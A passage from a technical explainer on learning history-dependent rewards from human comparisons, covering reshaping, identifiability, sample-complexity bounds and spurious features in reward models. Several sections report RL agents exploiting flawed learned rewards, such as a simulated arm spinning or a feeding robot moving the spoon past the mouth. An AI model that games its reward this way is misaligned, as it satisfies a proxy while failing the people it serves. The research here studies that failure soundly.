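| Trajectory | Chance under policy 1 | Chance under policy 2 | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best | 50% | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 50% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Worst | 0% | 20% | 0 | −2 |

Policy 1 has an average value of 3 under both utilities. Policy 2 has an average of 3.2 under the first and 2.8 under the second, so perfect comparisons of the three trajectories can't determine which policy the person would prefer.

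Sometimes the ordering does settle the matter. Drago and colleagues say that one policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good under every utility that matches the ordering. To test this, list the trajectories from best to worst and add up each policy's probabilities from the top:

| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best | 50% | 80% |
| Middle or better | 100% | 80% |
| Worst or better | 100% | 100% |

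One policy dominates another if its running total is at least as high in every row. Here policy 2 leads in the first row and policy 1 leads in the second, so neither dominates.

The test works because the difference in average value between the policies is a weighted sum of the differences between their running totals. Each weight is the utility gap between one trajectory and the next one down. With the first utility, policy 1's advantage is 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) + 2 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.2. With the second utility, the lower gap is 4 instead of 2, so the advantage is +0.2. From the ordering, we know only that the gaps are positive. If each policy has the larger running total in at least one row, some positive gaps will favour one policy and others will favour the other.

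The original two-room evaluator avoids this problem because it has only two levels of value. Every utility that matches its ordering ranks robots by their probability of inspecting both rooms. If the evaluator also prefers AB to BA, there are three levels, and the ordering no longer determines whether a robot that always follows BA is better than one that follows AB 80% of the time and misses a room otherwise.

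If the person can't compare some trajectories, a policy must pass the test for every complete ordering that agrees with the known preferences. Ten trajectories with no known preferences among them have 3,628,800 complete orderings. Drago and colleagues have no efficient way to perform this test and suspect that none exists. Several utilities can together represent an incomparable pair by ranking its two trajectories in opposite orders, but finding the smallest number of utilities needed is NP-hard.

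### Same returns, different step rewards

Even if we know the return of every two-room trajectory, we can divide its return between the two trips in many ways. One reward gives 1 point when the robot has seen both rooms. Another gives 0.5 for the first visit, then 0.5 for a new room or −0.5 for a repeat visit.

| Trajectory | Completion reward | Early reward | Return under both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
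| AB or BA | 0, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1 |
| AA or BB | 0, then 0 | 0.5, then −0.5 | 0 |

The returns are equal, so every comparison of two-trip episodes has the same predicted answer under both rewards. More data can't separate them.

The early reward is a reshaped version of the completion reward. Reshaping assigns a number called a potential to each situation and adds the change in potential to each step's reward:

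new reward = old reward + Φ(after) − Φ(before).

Here Φ is 0 at the start, 0.5 after one trip and 0 at the end of the episode. The robot gains 0.5 on the first trip and loses it on the second. In longer episodes, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one.

For current-state rewards, Φ can depend only on the environment's state. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of full trajectories leave exactly two kinds of ambiguity: reshaping by a potential that has the same value at every possible starting state, and arbitrary rewards for unreachable transitions. Their setting has endless trajectories and a discount factor γ, so the reshaping term becomes γΦ(after) − Φ(before).

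Their result extends to history-dependent rewards if we treat the state and hidden state together as an enlarged state. The potential can then depend on the hidden state too, or on the entire history if we don't know the hidden state. Any two rewards with equal returns on every complete episode differ only by the changes in such a history-dependent potential. After each partial history, let Φ be the second reward's total so far minus the first's. Φ starts and ends at zero, and adding its changes to the first reward gives the second.

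History dependence can allow far more reshaping. In the two-room example, a current-state reward without a clock allows none, because the robot is always in the same state between trips. With a history-dependent reward, the partial histories A and B can each have any potential. If the robot made twenty trips, there would be 1,048,574 non-empty partial histories, each with its own potential.

The following table summarizes what unlimited comparisons of complete episodes can determine. The Bradley–Terry column assumes that we know how noisy the person is.

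| Target | Perfect comparisons | Bradley–Terry comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering of trajectories | Determined | Determined |
| Returns | Any values in the right order | Determined up to an added constant |
| Step rewards | Many possibilities, even for given returns | Determined up to reshaping and an added constant |
| Hidden state | Many possibilities | Many possibilities |

### When the division between steps matters

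If the agent maximizes the same undiscounted return in the same kind of episode, reshaping doesn't change which policies are best. It can matter when training uses a discount factor that the comparison model left out. Suppose the learned reward pays 0.8 for a first visit to A but 0.2 for a first visit to B, then pays whatever is needed to bring the undiscounted return to 1 or 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns become

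- AB: 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98
- BA: 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92

The robot will always start with room A, although the person likes both orders equally. The completion reward would give 0.9 for either order. Using the same discount factor in the comparison model and in training would avoid this problem.

Episodes that end early can cause larger errors. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for only one trip, and the robot must choose between visiting A and doing another job worth 0.3. Under the early reward it visits A, which earns 0.5. Under the completion reward it does the other job, because a single visit earns nothing. Comparisons of equal-length episodes also can't detect whether 1 point has been added to every step, which would encourage a robot to prolong an episode that it could finish sooner.

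Rewards that agree on two-trip episodes can also differ on longer ones. If the robot makes three trips and the reward rules stay the same, AAB earns 1 point under the completion reward but 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 under the early reward. A learner trained only on two-trip episodes has no evidence for choosing between these values.

One remedy is to ask people to compare unfinished episodes. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, determine a current-state reward completely except on impossible transitions. For a history-dependent reward, comparisons of all the beginnings of episodes, including the empty one, are enough, because they determine the total reward after each history, and the difference between successive totals is the step reward. For example, a person should choose a single visit to A over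 no visit 50% of the time under the completion reward and 62% of the time under the early reward.

However, this assumes that people judge only what has happened so far. A person who cares only about completion may still prefer the visit to A because it brings the robot closer to finishing, and their choices would then fit the early reward. The assumed model of choice also affects how well comparisons can identify the reward. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the regret model has better identifiability properties than the model based on summed rewards.

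### Why the memory is not unique

The hidden state has no natural names or coordinates. We could swap the names of two machine states, or reverse the sign of every number in a recurrent network's memory and adjust the rest of the network to match, without changing any predictions. So in plots like those of Early and colleagues, the separation between agents with and without a key is meaningful, but which group appears on the left is arbitrary.

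We could also split *A only* into two states that give the same rewards, one for a single visit to A and one for repeated visits. Choosing the smallest machine removes such duplicates.

Reshaping can also add a potential that depends on something the person doesn't care about. Suppose the reward function adds 0.3 if the robot turns left on its first trip, then subtracts that 0.3 on the second. The model must store whether the robot turned left, but the returns don't change, so comparisons of complete episodes can't show that this memory is unnecessary. Favoring smaller reward machines during learning would exclude it. Finding a fact in a recurrent network's hidden state doesn't prove that the person's judgments depend on it.

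Some histories may also be missing from the data. Suppose a robot must visit room A to unlock room B, and every episode begins with A. The training data then contain no episode in which the robot visits B first. A current-state reward could still learn the value of visiting B from visits made after A. A history-dependent reward could assign any value to visiting B first and still fit the data, which would matter if the robot moved to a building with no locks.

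Even data that covers every memory state may not be enough to distinguish two models. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give the example of a maze with two actions, *wait* and *run*. Waiting produces a random left or right signal. In one model, the maze stores the first signal, and running shows it again. In the other, running produces a new random signal. If an agent always waits, the first model enters each of its two memory states half the time, but both models predict the data equally well, so collecting more data never changes their relative probability. To tell them apart, the agent has to run after receiving a signal.

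Murjani and Patel's algorithm finds such experiments by running two candidate models side by side. It searches for a reachable pair of memory states in which the models predict different results for an action the agent sometimes takes. If no such pair exists, data from that agent can't distinguish the models. The search takes time proportional to the size of the combined machine, and its answers matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models tested.

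These models predict what the agent observes at each step, which can include the reward. Comparisons provide less information, so if two reward machines predict the same rewards on every available trajectory, comparing those trajectories can't distinguish them either. A similar search would help with the automaton that tracked whether the number of visits to B was odd. It agrees with the correct machine on all two-trip episodes but disagrees after one trip, so asking the person to compare a single visit to A with a single visit to B would reveal the mistake. The learner must already have both candidates, though, because Murjani and Patel's method tests a given pair and doesn't search for unknown alternatives.

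### Inferring the memory from behaviour

An expert's behaviour can also show which histories lead to different machine states. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) assume that the learner knows the event labels and the expert's probability of taking each action after each history up to a certain length. The expert favours better actions but chooses partly at random. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that assigns different states to any two histories that the expert's behaviour distinguishes, and a second step finds rewards that explain the expert's actions.

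Two reward machines are *policy-equivalent* if they lead to the same expert behaviour after every history that the environment can produce. Behaviour alone can't distinguish such machines. Reshaping is part of the reason. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one expert policy determines a current-state reward only up to reshaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an expert's behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines such a reward up to a constant.

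For reward machines, Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

(number of environment states) × (maximum number of machine states)²

are long enough to recover the policy-equivalence class. The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side in the environment. The formula counts the possible combinations of their states and the environment's state. A longer history must repeat a combination, so we can cut out the loop between the two occurrences without changing where the history ends. Any disagreement with the expert's behaviour must therefore show up within this length.

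In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in order on a grid with 16 cells. With at most four machine states, the formula gives a history length of 16 × 4² = 256, but length 6 was enough to recover the machine up to renaming of its states. Another test, on a nine-cell grid with a hallway between the rooms, used histories of length 9 because the agent needed more steps to reach every machine state.

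They also tried learning from recorded demonstrations, which give only estimates of the action probabilities. In a block-stacking task, 5,000 demonstrations left four possible machines. A million left two, the correct machine and a renamed copy.

Real behaviour was harder to explain. The researchers fitted a reward machine to recordings of mice exploring a maze. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero because the mice had never taken those actions in those situations. The distance from the mice's estimated policy was 2.66 for the policy implied by the machine, 2.71 when the machine was allowed three states, and 2.97 for a random policy. The machine therefore explained the mice's behaviour only slightly better than random choice did, and the experiment doesn't show that the mice had the inferred goal.

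The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues also infers the event labels, so the solution is even less unique because the labels can be renamed too. On the patrol task, the solver found 36 solutions, all of them the same machine with different names. With the starting state and the first label fixed, there were six ways to name the remaining machine states and six ways to name the remaining labels.

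The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, so checking all of them soon becomes impractical. The paper's active method samples some of the machines that still fit the evidence and looks for two histories that lead to the same state in about half of the sampled machines and to different states in the rest. It then compares the expert's action probabilities after the two histories. If the probabilities differ, the method can rule out every machine that puts both histories in the same state.

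On the patrol task, this method started with 1,152 candidate solutions and sampled 200 at a time. By length 13, it had eliminated all but the 36 correct solutions in 29 of 30 trials, whereas random questions left an average of 378 candidates. The method stored about 292,000 pairs of histories that the expert's behaviour separated, compared with 414 million for an exhaustive search up to length 9. In a warehouse task with pickup, drop-off and danger zones, a version that sampled 100 candidates succeeded in all 15 trials by length 12.

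The active method requires the expert's action probabilities after any chosen history, which is much more information than a person usually provides in a few demonstrations. Comparisons can also reveal differences that behaviour doesn't show. In another block-stacking task from the 2025 paper, the robot had to build two configurations in order and avoid a third. After either success or failure, its actions could no longer affect its reward, so the expert acted at random. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted this behaviour. With a limit of three states, the solver found only one machine, up to renaming of the states, because success and failure could share a state. A person comparing a successful trajectory with a failed one would prefer the successful one.

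## How much more data does history dependence cost?

Suppose an environment has 10 states and 4 actions, and each episode lasts 5 steps. A reward that depends only on the current state and action has 40 values to learn. If every 5-step sequence of states and actions could have its own value, there would be 40⁵, or about 102 million. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number is (SA)^H, so each extra step in this example multiplies it by 40.

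Nobody can judge 102 million trajectories, so a learner has to assume that many histories have the same effect. With that assumption, it can need far less data. If the two-room robot makes twenty trips, learning a separate good-or-bad verdict for each of the 2²⁰ possible episodes takes about a million answers. There are also 2²⁰ ways to fill in the table of a four-state machine that reads two event labels and outputs 0 or 1 in each state, but finding the right machine takes only 20 answers if each one rules out half of the remaining machines.

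However, an answer may rule out far fewer than half of the reward functions the learner considers possible. How much more data history dependence requires therefore depends on how many of these functions there are and how much each judgment reveals about which one is right.

### Separating the environment from the evaluator

Kausik and colleagues prove a bound that contains both quantities. In their model, an evaluator with unobserved internal states gives a noisy yes-or-no response at p of the H steps, so p = 1 covers the usual case of one verdict at the end. They give the learner a set of candidate functions from histories to rewards and assume the true one is among them.

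The POR-UCRL algorithm keeps every model of the environment and every reward function that fits the data reasonably well. Before each episode, it finds the policy with the highest value under any combination of these and runs it. The policy is good if that optimistic estimate was right, and otherwise the episode provides evidence against the estimate.

The usual measure of such an algorithm is its regret, which here means the total value it loses over T episodes compared with following the best policy from the start. (This is different from the regret that people may use to judge clips.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of POR-UCRL is at most

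(pS√(HA) + Σₕ √(d_E,h · d_C,h)) √T,

where the sum runs over the p steps with feedback. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode, which shrinks as 1/√T. Halving the average loss therefore takes four times as many episodes, and so does making up for a factor in brackets that is twice as large.

The two dimensions describe the set of candidate reward functions:

- The **covering dimension** d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to have one close to every candidate. It measures how many really different candidates there are.
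- The **eluder dimension** d_E is the length of the longest series of histories in which each one could still surprise the learner. A history can surprise the learner if two candidates nearly agree on all the earlier histories in the series but disagree on this one.

The first term in the brackets comes from learning how the environment works, and it is no longer exponential. The environment is still Markovian, so the algorithm can pool data from every visit to a state, whatever came before. An algorithm that treated each history as a new state would have to learn the transitions separately for each history. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and one verdict, this term is 10√20, or about 45.

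Learning the reward can still take an exponential amount of data, but the exponential growth is now contained in the dimensions d_E and d_C. If the candidates include every possible function of a five-step trajectory, the eluder dimension d_E is about 102 million. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the trajectory, both dimensions are about d.

A learner can't avoid the need for extra data by ignoring history. In another of Kausik and colleagues' examples, a light is off at the first step and has a 50% chance of being on at each later step. The agent must take one action until the light first comes on and the other action from then on. When the light is off, a policy without memory can't tell whether it has been on before. Even if the policy can change with the time step, it succeeds in at most three quarters of long enough episodes, however much data the learner has.

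### The combination lock

A lock with four digits and ten options for each may take 10,000 tries to open if you only learn at the end whether it opened. If it clicks whenever all the digits so far are right, you can find the combination one digit at a time in about 40 tries.

Kausik and colleagues use this lock to show how much the timing of feedback can matter. There are 10,000 candidate combinations, so the covering dimension is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. But a failed attempt rules out just one combination, so the eluder dimension is close to 10,000.

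They also consider clicks that are sometimes too faint to hear. If you miss half of them, trying each digit up to seven times in each position finds all four digits about 97% of the time, in at most 280 tries. If you get only a verdict at the end, and it is equally unreliable, the same approach could take 70,000 tries.

No algorithm can avoid this growth. Kausik and colleagues treat each complete sequence as a separate slot machine and derive a lower bound on regret of order √(A^H · T) for a lock with one verdict at the end. For the four-digit lock and 10,000 episodes, the bound is √(10,000 × 10,000) = 10,000, so apart from a constant factor, a learner may fail in every episode. The reward part of their upper bound grows at the same rate, with an extra factor of √9.2. A fifth digit would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

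The lock needs very little memory, since an evaluator who knows the combination only has to track the current position and whether there has been a mistake. It is still hard to learn from final verdicts because nearly every trajectory gets the same one. A small hidden state therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward is easy to learn from such verdicts. In the two-room example, half of all two-trip episodes are good, so even a single verdict at the end is informative.

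Changing what the person reports shows where the cost comes from:

| Report | Maximum number of tries |
|---|---:|
| Which digits are right | 10 |
| How many digits are right | 37 |
| A click after each digit until the first mistake | 40 |
| Whether the whole combination is right | 10,000 |

If each digit of a combination lock counts separately, as in a sum of step rewards, a single total at the end is enough. You can start with any combination, change one digit at a time and see whether the total rises. If a digit counts only when the earlier ones are right, a click after each correct digit still keeps the number of tries low. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of digits when the only feedback is an all-or-nothing verdict at the end. A final score that counts the correct digits before the first mistake would give the same information as the clicks, so an end-of-episode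 judgment can be much more useful if it gives partial credit.

An algorithm also has to use intermediate feedback well. The guarantee for POR-UCRL stays exponential even with clicks, because the algorithm learns the reward at each step separately and does not use the fact that a correct fourth digit requires three correct digits before it. Kausik and colleagues get a better guarantee from GOLF, an existing algorithm that learns the expected future reward after each history and links the estimates for successive steps. They consider errors at a step only once the errors at earlier steps are small, which reduces the relevant dimension for the four-digit lock from at least 9,998 to 10. For practical systems, they recommend using one network for all steps instead of one for each step.

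### The cost of late feedback alone

Some of the extra data needed to learn from final judgments goes towards dividing one score among many steps, which is necessary even when the rewards don't depend on history. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from feedback on each step by at most a factor polynomial in the episode length, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well.

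Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed when learning from a fixed dataset. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with one final score each, where H is the number of steps. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is of order H³/ε². The extra factor is H, so a 20-step task might need about 20 times as many trajectories. They use an environment with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions to prove that this factor is unavoidable, so the difficulty comes entirely from compressing the rewards into one score.

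They then replace the sum with a product, so that an episode has value 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Whether a step succeeds still depends only on the current state and action. For this objective, any learner's expected loss can be as high as

¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)),

where n is the number of trajectories. With 20 steps, the loss can stay above 1/8 until the dataset has more than 262,000 trajectories. The data cover each individual action well, but nearly every trajectory contains at least one failure and therefore says nothing about which of the other steps succeeded.

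Ren and Xie's positive results for other objectives require the outcome to preserve enough information about the step rewards. Ren and Xie measure this by how similar the outcomes of two different sets of step rewards can be. They also assume the learner knows how the step rewards combine. Someone who collects ratings from people usually doesn't know how they combine, and would have to learn that too.

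When coverage is poor, learning from feedback given only at the end of an episode can take far more episodes than learning from feedback on each step, even when the rewards add up. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that collects its own data. Their algorithm needs on the order of C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d describes the size of the set of candidate functions. C is small if one fixed distribution of states and actions could cover everything that any policy might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of episodes exponential in d, while learning from feedback on each step takes only about d²/ε². This is compatible with the algorithm's bound because C can itself be exponentially large.

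### When someone supplies the features or the machine

History dependence can require little extra data if the learner knows in advance which facts about the history might matter. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021), a person gives one good-or-bad verdict per episode. The probability of a good verdict is a logistic function of a weighted sum of d known trajectory features, and the learner must learn the weights. With "visited both rooms" as a feature, one weight would be enough for the two-room example.

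Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret grows as √N over N episodes. The part of their bound that comes from learning the weights grows as d^3.5, which Kausik and colleagues later reduced to d, leaving aside factors for the shape of the logistic curve. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of this part, so its dependence on d falls from d⁷ to d².

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extends the approach to comparisons. In each round, the learner runs two policies and a person chooses the better trajectory. The main difficulty is the number of history-dependent policies, which is as large as 4 to the power of 102 million in the five-step example, but only policies that are optimal for some set of weights matter. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate all of these is polynomial, and they get regret that grows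 as √T with factors polynomial in S, A, H and d.

All of this depends on someone supplying the right features, because more human judgments can't make up for a missing feature. A recurrent network doesn't need a list of features, but training it means searching a much larger set of functions.

A learner that knows the reward machine needs almost no extra data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) studies machines whose transitions can be random. In its example, a warehouse robot must collect an item and deliver it, but the item has a 20% chance of not being ready and the delivery point has a 10% chance of being occupied. With ordinary state augmentation, the regret over T steps is at least of order √(HQSAT), where Q is the number of machine states. Lin and Zhang's algorithm reduces this to √(HSAT) when T is large enough, and no algorithm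 can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors.

The saving comes from using each observation for every machine state. If the robot learns that a corridor is often blocked, it can use that fact both before and after it collects the item. For a four-state machine, removing Q from the regret bound halves the bound, which corresponds to needing a quarter of the data. But the other terms in the bound become less important only slowly as T grows. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode, Lin and Zhang's condition requires T to be at least about 2 million steps.

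They also show that an agent can explore before anyone has specified a reward. After a number of episodes polynomial in S, A and H, the agent has a good enough model of the environment to plan for *any* history-dependent reward. Human judgments would then be needed only to learn the reward. However, the result assumes that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given, which may be computationally hard.

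### Comparisons are not just noisy ratings

Kausik and colleagues prove that one way of reducing learning from comparisons to learning from ratings fails if the aim is for both policies to be good. The reduction treats a comparison as a noisy rating of the difference between two trajectories. The learner runs two copies of the environment side by side, treats the pair of policies as a single policy, and uses any algorithm designed for ratings.

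This happens because the algorithm picks policies that make the difference as large as possible. In the two-room example, it ends up comparing AB with AA, which differ by 1. The average value of the two policies is then 0.5 below the best, so the total regret reaches about 500 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. One of the two policies is still excellent, so this would do little harm if people were only labelling clips, but it would matter if a deployed chatbot showed users two replies and one was always terrible.

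Kausik and colleagues' corrected method works as follows:

1. Keep all the models of the environment and the reward that are consistent with the data so far, allowing for noise.
2. Keep only policies that are optimal under at least one of these models.
3. Among those policies, run the pair whose difference in value the models disagree about most.
4. Use the person's choice to narrow down the models, and repeat.

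Once the data rule out AA as a possible best policy, the learner never runs it again. With this method, the regret bound for comparisons has the same form as the one for ratings. The eluder dimension for differences in reward is at most about nine times the original, so the part of the bound that depends on it grows by a factor of at most about three.

These bounds leave out a factor that can be large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people almost always choose the better trajectory when the difference in value is big, so their choices give little information about its exact size. A common measure of this problem is the inverse slope of the logistic curve, eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ for a difference of x. This is 4 when the trajectories are equally good, about 150 for a difference of 5, and about 22,000 for a difference of 10. Ren and Xie find the same main dependence on episode length for comparisons as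 for final scores, but this excludes constants that depend on the comparison model.

The guarantees also weaken when the states are continuous. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, assume that the reward and the environment's transitions are smooth functions of the state and action, and that the learner gets one comparison per pair of episodes. Their reward depends only on the current state and action. Over K comparisons, they bound the regret by a quantity that grows as K^(1−c), where

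c = (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)) and β = 1 + 2ν/d.

Here ν measures smoothness and d is the number of state and action variables. With ν = 2.5 and d = 5, β is 2 and c is 1/12. The bound on the average loss then shrinks as K^(−1/12), so halving it takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many comparisons.

A memory would make this worse, even if someone supplied the correct one. Adding a two-number hidden state to the inputs would raise d from 5 to 7, and halving the bound would then take about 300,000 times as many comparisons. These figures describe a worst-case guarantee, and a learner may do much better on a particular task.

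## Which spurious features of a trajectory do reward models learn?

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if all the good trajectories share a feature the person doesn't care about. Suppose the corridor outside the two rooms has a door at one end. In every training episode, the robot finishes near the door if it has inspected both rooms and far from it otherwise. One reward gives 1 point for inspecting both rooms, and another gives 1 point for finishing near the door. Each training trajectory has the same return under both rewards, so no comparison of these trajectories can distinguish the two rewards. But an agent trained on the second reward can drive straight to the door without inspecting either room.

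Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanies the preferred behaviour but doesn't cause the preference. Michaud, Gleave and Russell warned in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that such correlations may not hold in new situations. Policy training makes this more likely because it pushes the agent towards whatever the learned reward scores highest, including behaviour on which the learned and true rewards differ.

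The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If the door indicates the wrong trajectory in 1 out of 100 comparisons, a model that uses only the door will still predict 99% of choices.

### Does memory add shortcuts?

A current-state reward can learn a version of the door shortcut by paying for every step near the door. A model with access to history can use many other features:

- **Elapsed time:** if the robot usually finishes its second inspection late in the episode, the model may reward anything that happens late.
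- **Length:** if inspecting both rooms takes longer, the model may reward long episodes. (A current-state reward can do this too, by paying a constant amount per step.)
- **Event order:** if every good training episode visits A first, the model may reward AB but not BA.
- **Final frame:** the model may count steps and reward the robot's position only at the end, ignoring everything before it.

Some of these features will match the judgments by chance. Suppose a learner has five good and five bad trajectories, each containing the same 20 events in random order. The order of any two events has a 1 in 512 chance of separating good from bad perfectly. There are 190 pairs of events, so an average of 0.37 pairs will do so. For 20 yes-or-no facts that are each true half the time, the average is 0.04. With 20 trajectories instead of ten, the chance for each pair of events falls to about 1 in 524,000.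 More data quickly removes these chance matches, but it doesn't remove the door's match with the judgments, which results from how the trajectories were produced.

However, a model without memory may be more likely to rely on the door. Suppose 90% of good episodes end near it and 90% of bad ones end elsewhere. A memoryless model can't record which rooms the robot has visited, so the door may be its best predictor. If it guesses when the door doesn't distinguish two episodes, it still predicts 90% of the choices between good and bad ones. A recurrent model can learn from the exceptions that the rooms explain the choices better, but if the data contain no exceptions, memory adds to the risk of learning a spurious feature.

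No published study appears to have trained memoryless and recurrent reward models on the same misleading comparisons, so the size of the added risk is unknown. The closest evidence is the Key model of Early and colleagues, which learned to treat time spent in the treasure zone as a sign that the agent had the key. Both this mistake and the task itself required memory, so a fair test would give the memoryless model a correct record of the rooms visited, allowing both models to express the preference, and then move the door.

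### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of causal confusion in learning from comparisons. Its reward models were memoryless, so it shows how the problem arises but not how much a model's memory adds to it. The study used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

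The researchers produced trajectories by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert's actions with random ones. A program compared them using the true reward. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 pairs. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for an agent trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Score by learned reward | Score by true reward | Success rate |
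|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranks the worse agent higher. The agents therefore failed because they found behaviour that the reward model scored above the correct behaviour, not because policy training went badly.

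In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Faster joints were associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight did little harm on ordinary trajectories, but spinning took the speed far outside its usual range. Joint angles and speeds are distractor features, which have no effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such features one after another, Reacher performance rose almost linearly.

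Removing distractors did not help in Feeding because the model misused a relevant feature. The robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The agent then moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the learned reward was even higher.

A larger reward network can make the problem harder to see. In one comparison, a larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training trajectories (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that agents found during policy training (0.707 versus 0.598). The extra capacity did not add memory, but a recurrent model could fail in the same way.

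### Noisy answers and missing facts

Tien and colleagues then added errors to the comparisons. When the simulated person chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong, but the agents did much worse. The agents also did worse when the comparisons left out pairs in which both trajectories were poor. In both cases, the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

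Missing information had an even larger effect. In one Feeding experiment, agents succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included every fact that affected the true reward. When the input left out what happened to the food, they succeeded 4% of the time, moving the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. A memoryless reward model similarly lacks information it needs when the reward depends on an earlier event.

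Itch Scratching was the task that came closest to having a history-dependent reward. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target far enough from its previous point of contact, without pressing too hard. The state included the tool's previous position and force, but the reward model failed to learn this rule, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Adding a feature indicating whether a scratch had occurred sharply improved performance. A reward model can therefore fail even when it has the necessary history, because a simpler pattern may fit the comparisons nearly as well.

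Two obvious fixes failed. One subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent's behaviour looked different from the training data, but the agents learned to exploit errors in the penalty too. The other collected new comparisons from the current agent over 50 rounds, but the agents still performed poorly even though the reward model's test error stayed low. The researchers describe this second experiment as preliminary, so it doesn't rule out better ways of choosing which comparisons to ask for.

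### Choosing better questions from fixed data

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied whether better questions help when the trajectories already exist, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They built six small grid tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. Successful agents go to the goal and stop, so calm water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. Because the ripples show whether the agent has just moved, even a reward model with no memory can use that information.

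In the other tasks, the misleading feature is the usual position of the goal or the usual colour of the key. These correlations hold in 90% of training environments but not in the test environments.

The IMPEC method keeps a list of trajectories ranked from best to worst. It uses a neural network that represents uncertainty about its own weights, and picks the new trajectory for which learning its place in the list would reduce that uncertainty most. A person's answers determine where the trajectory belongs, and IMPEC then infers how it compares with the rest of the list. For instance, if it is better than the fifth trajectory, it must also be better than the sixth.

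Each method was limited to 300 questions on the simpler tasks and 600 on Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table shows average returns over five runs. The p-values are for the hypothesis that IMPEC is better than standard learning from random pairs.

| Task | Misleading feature | Standard | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
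| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Goal position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Key colour | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Door position | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The improvement is promising, but only one of the six differences is significant at the 5% level. Most of the variation came from whether a run learned the wrong goal. In a separate set of 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.082). A method that chose informative pairs without keeping a ranked list also failed six times.

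Chen and colleagues found that the standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as reliable as IMPEC. They count this as ten times the data, but IMPEC asked 300 questions in total, starting with 150 random pairs, so the standard method needed five times as many answers. IMPEC may be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons.

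A method like this can only choose among existing trajectories. If every episode that covers both rooms ends near the door, asking the questions in a different order won't reveal that the person doesn't care about the door.

### Asking people for reasons

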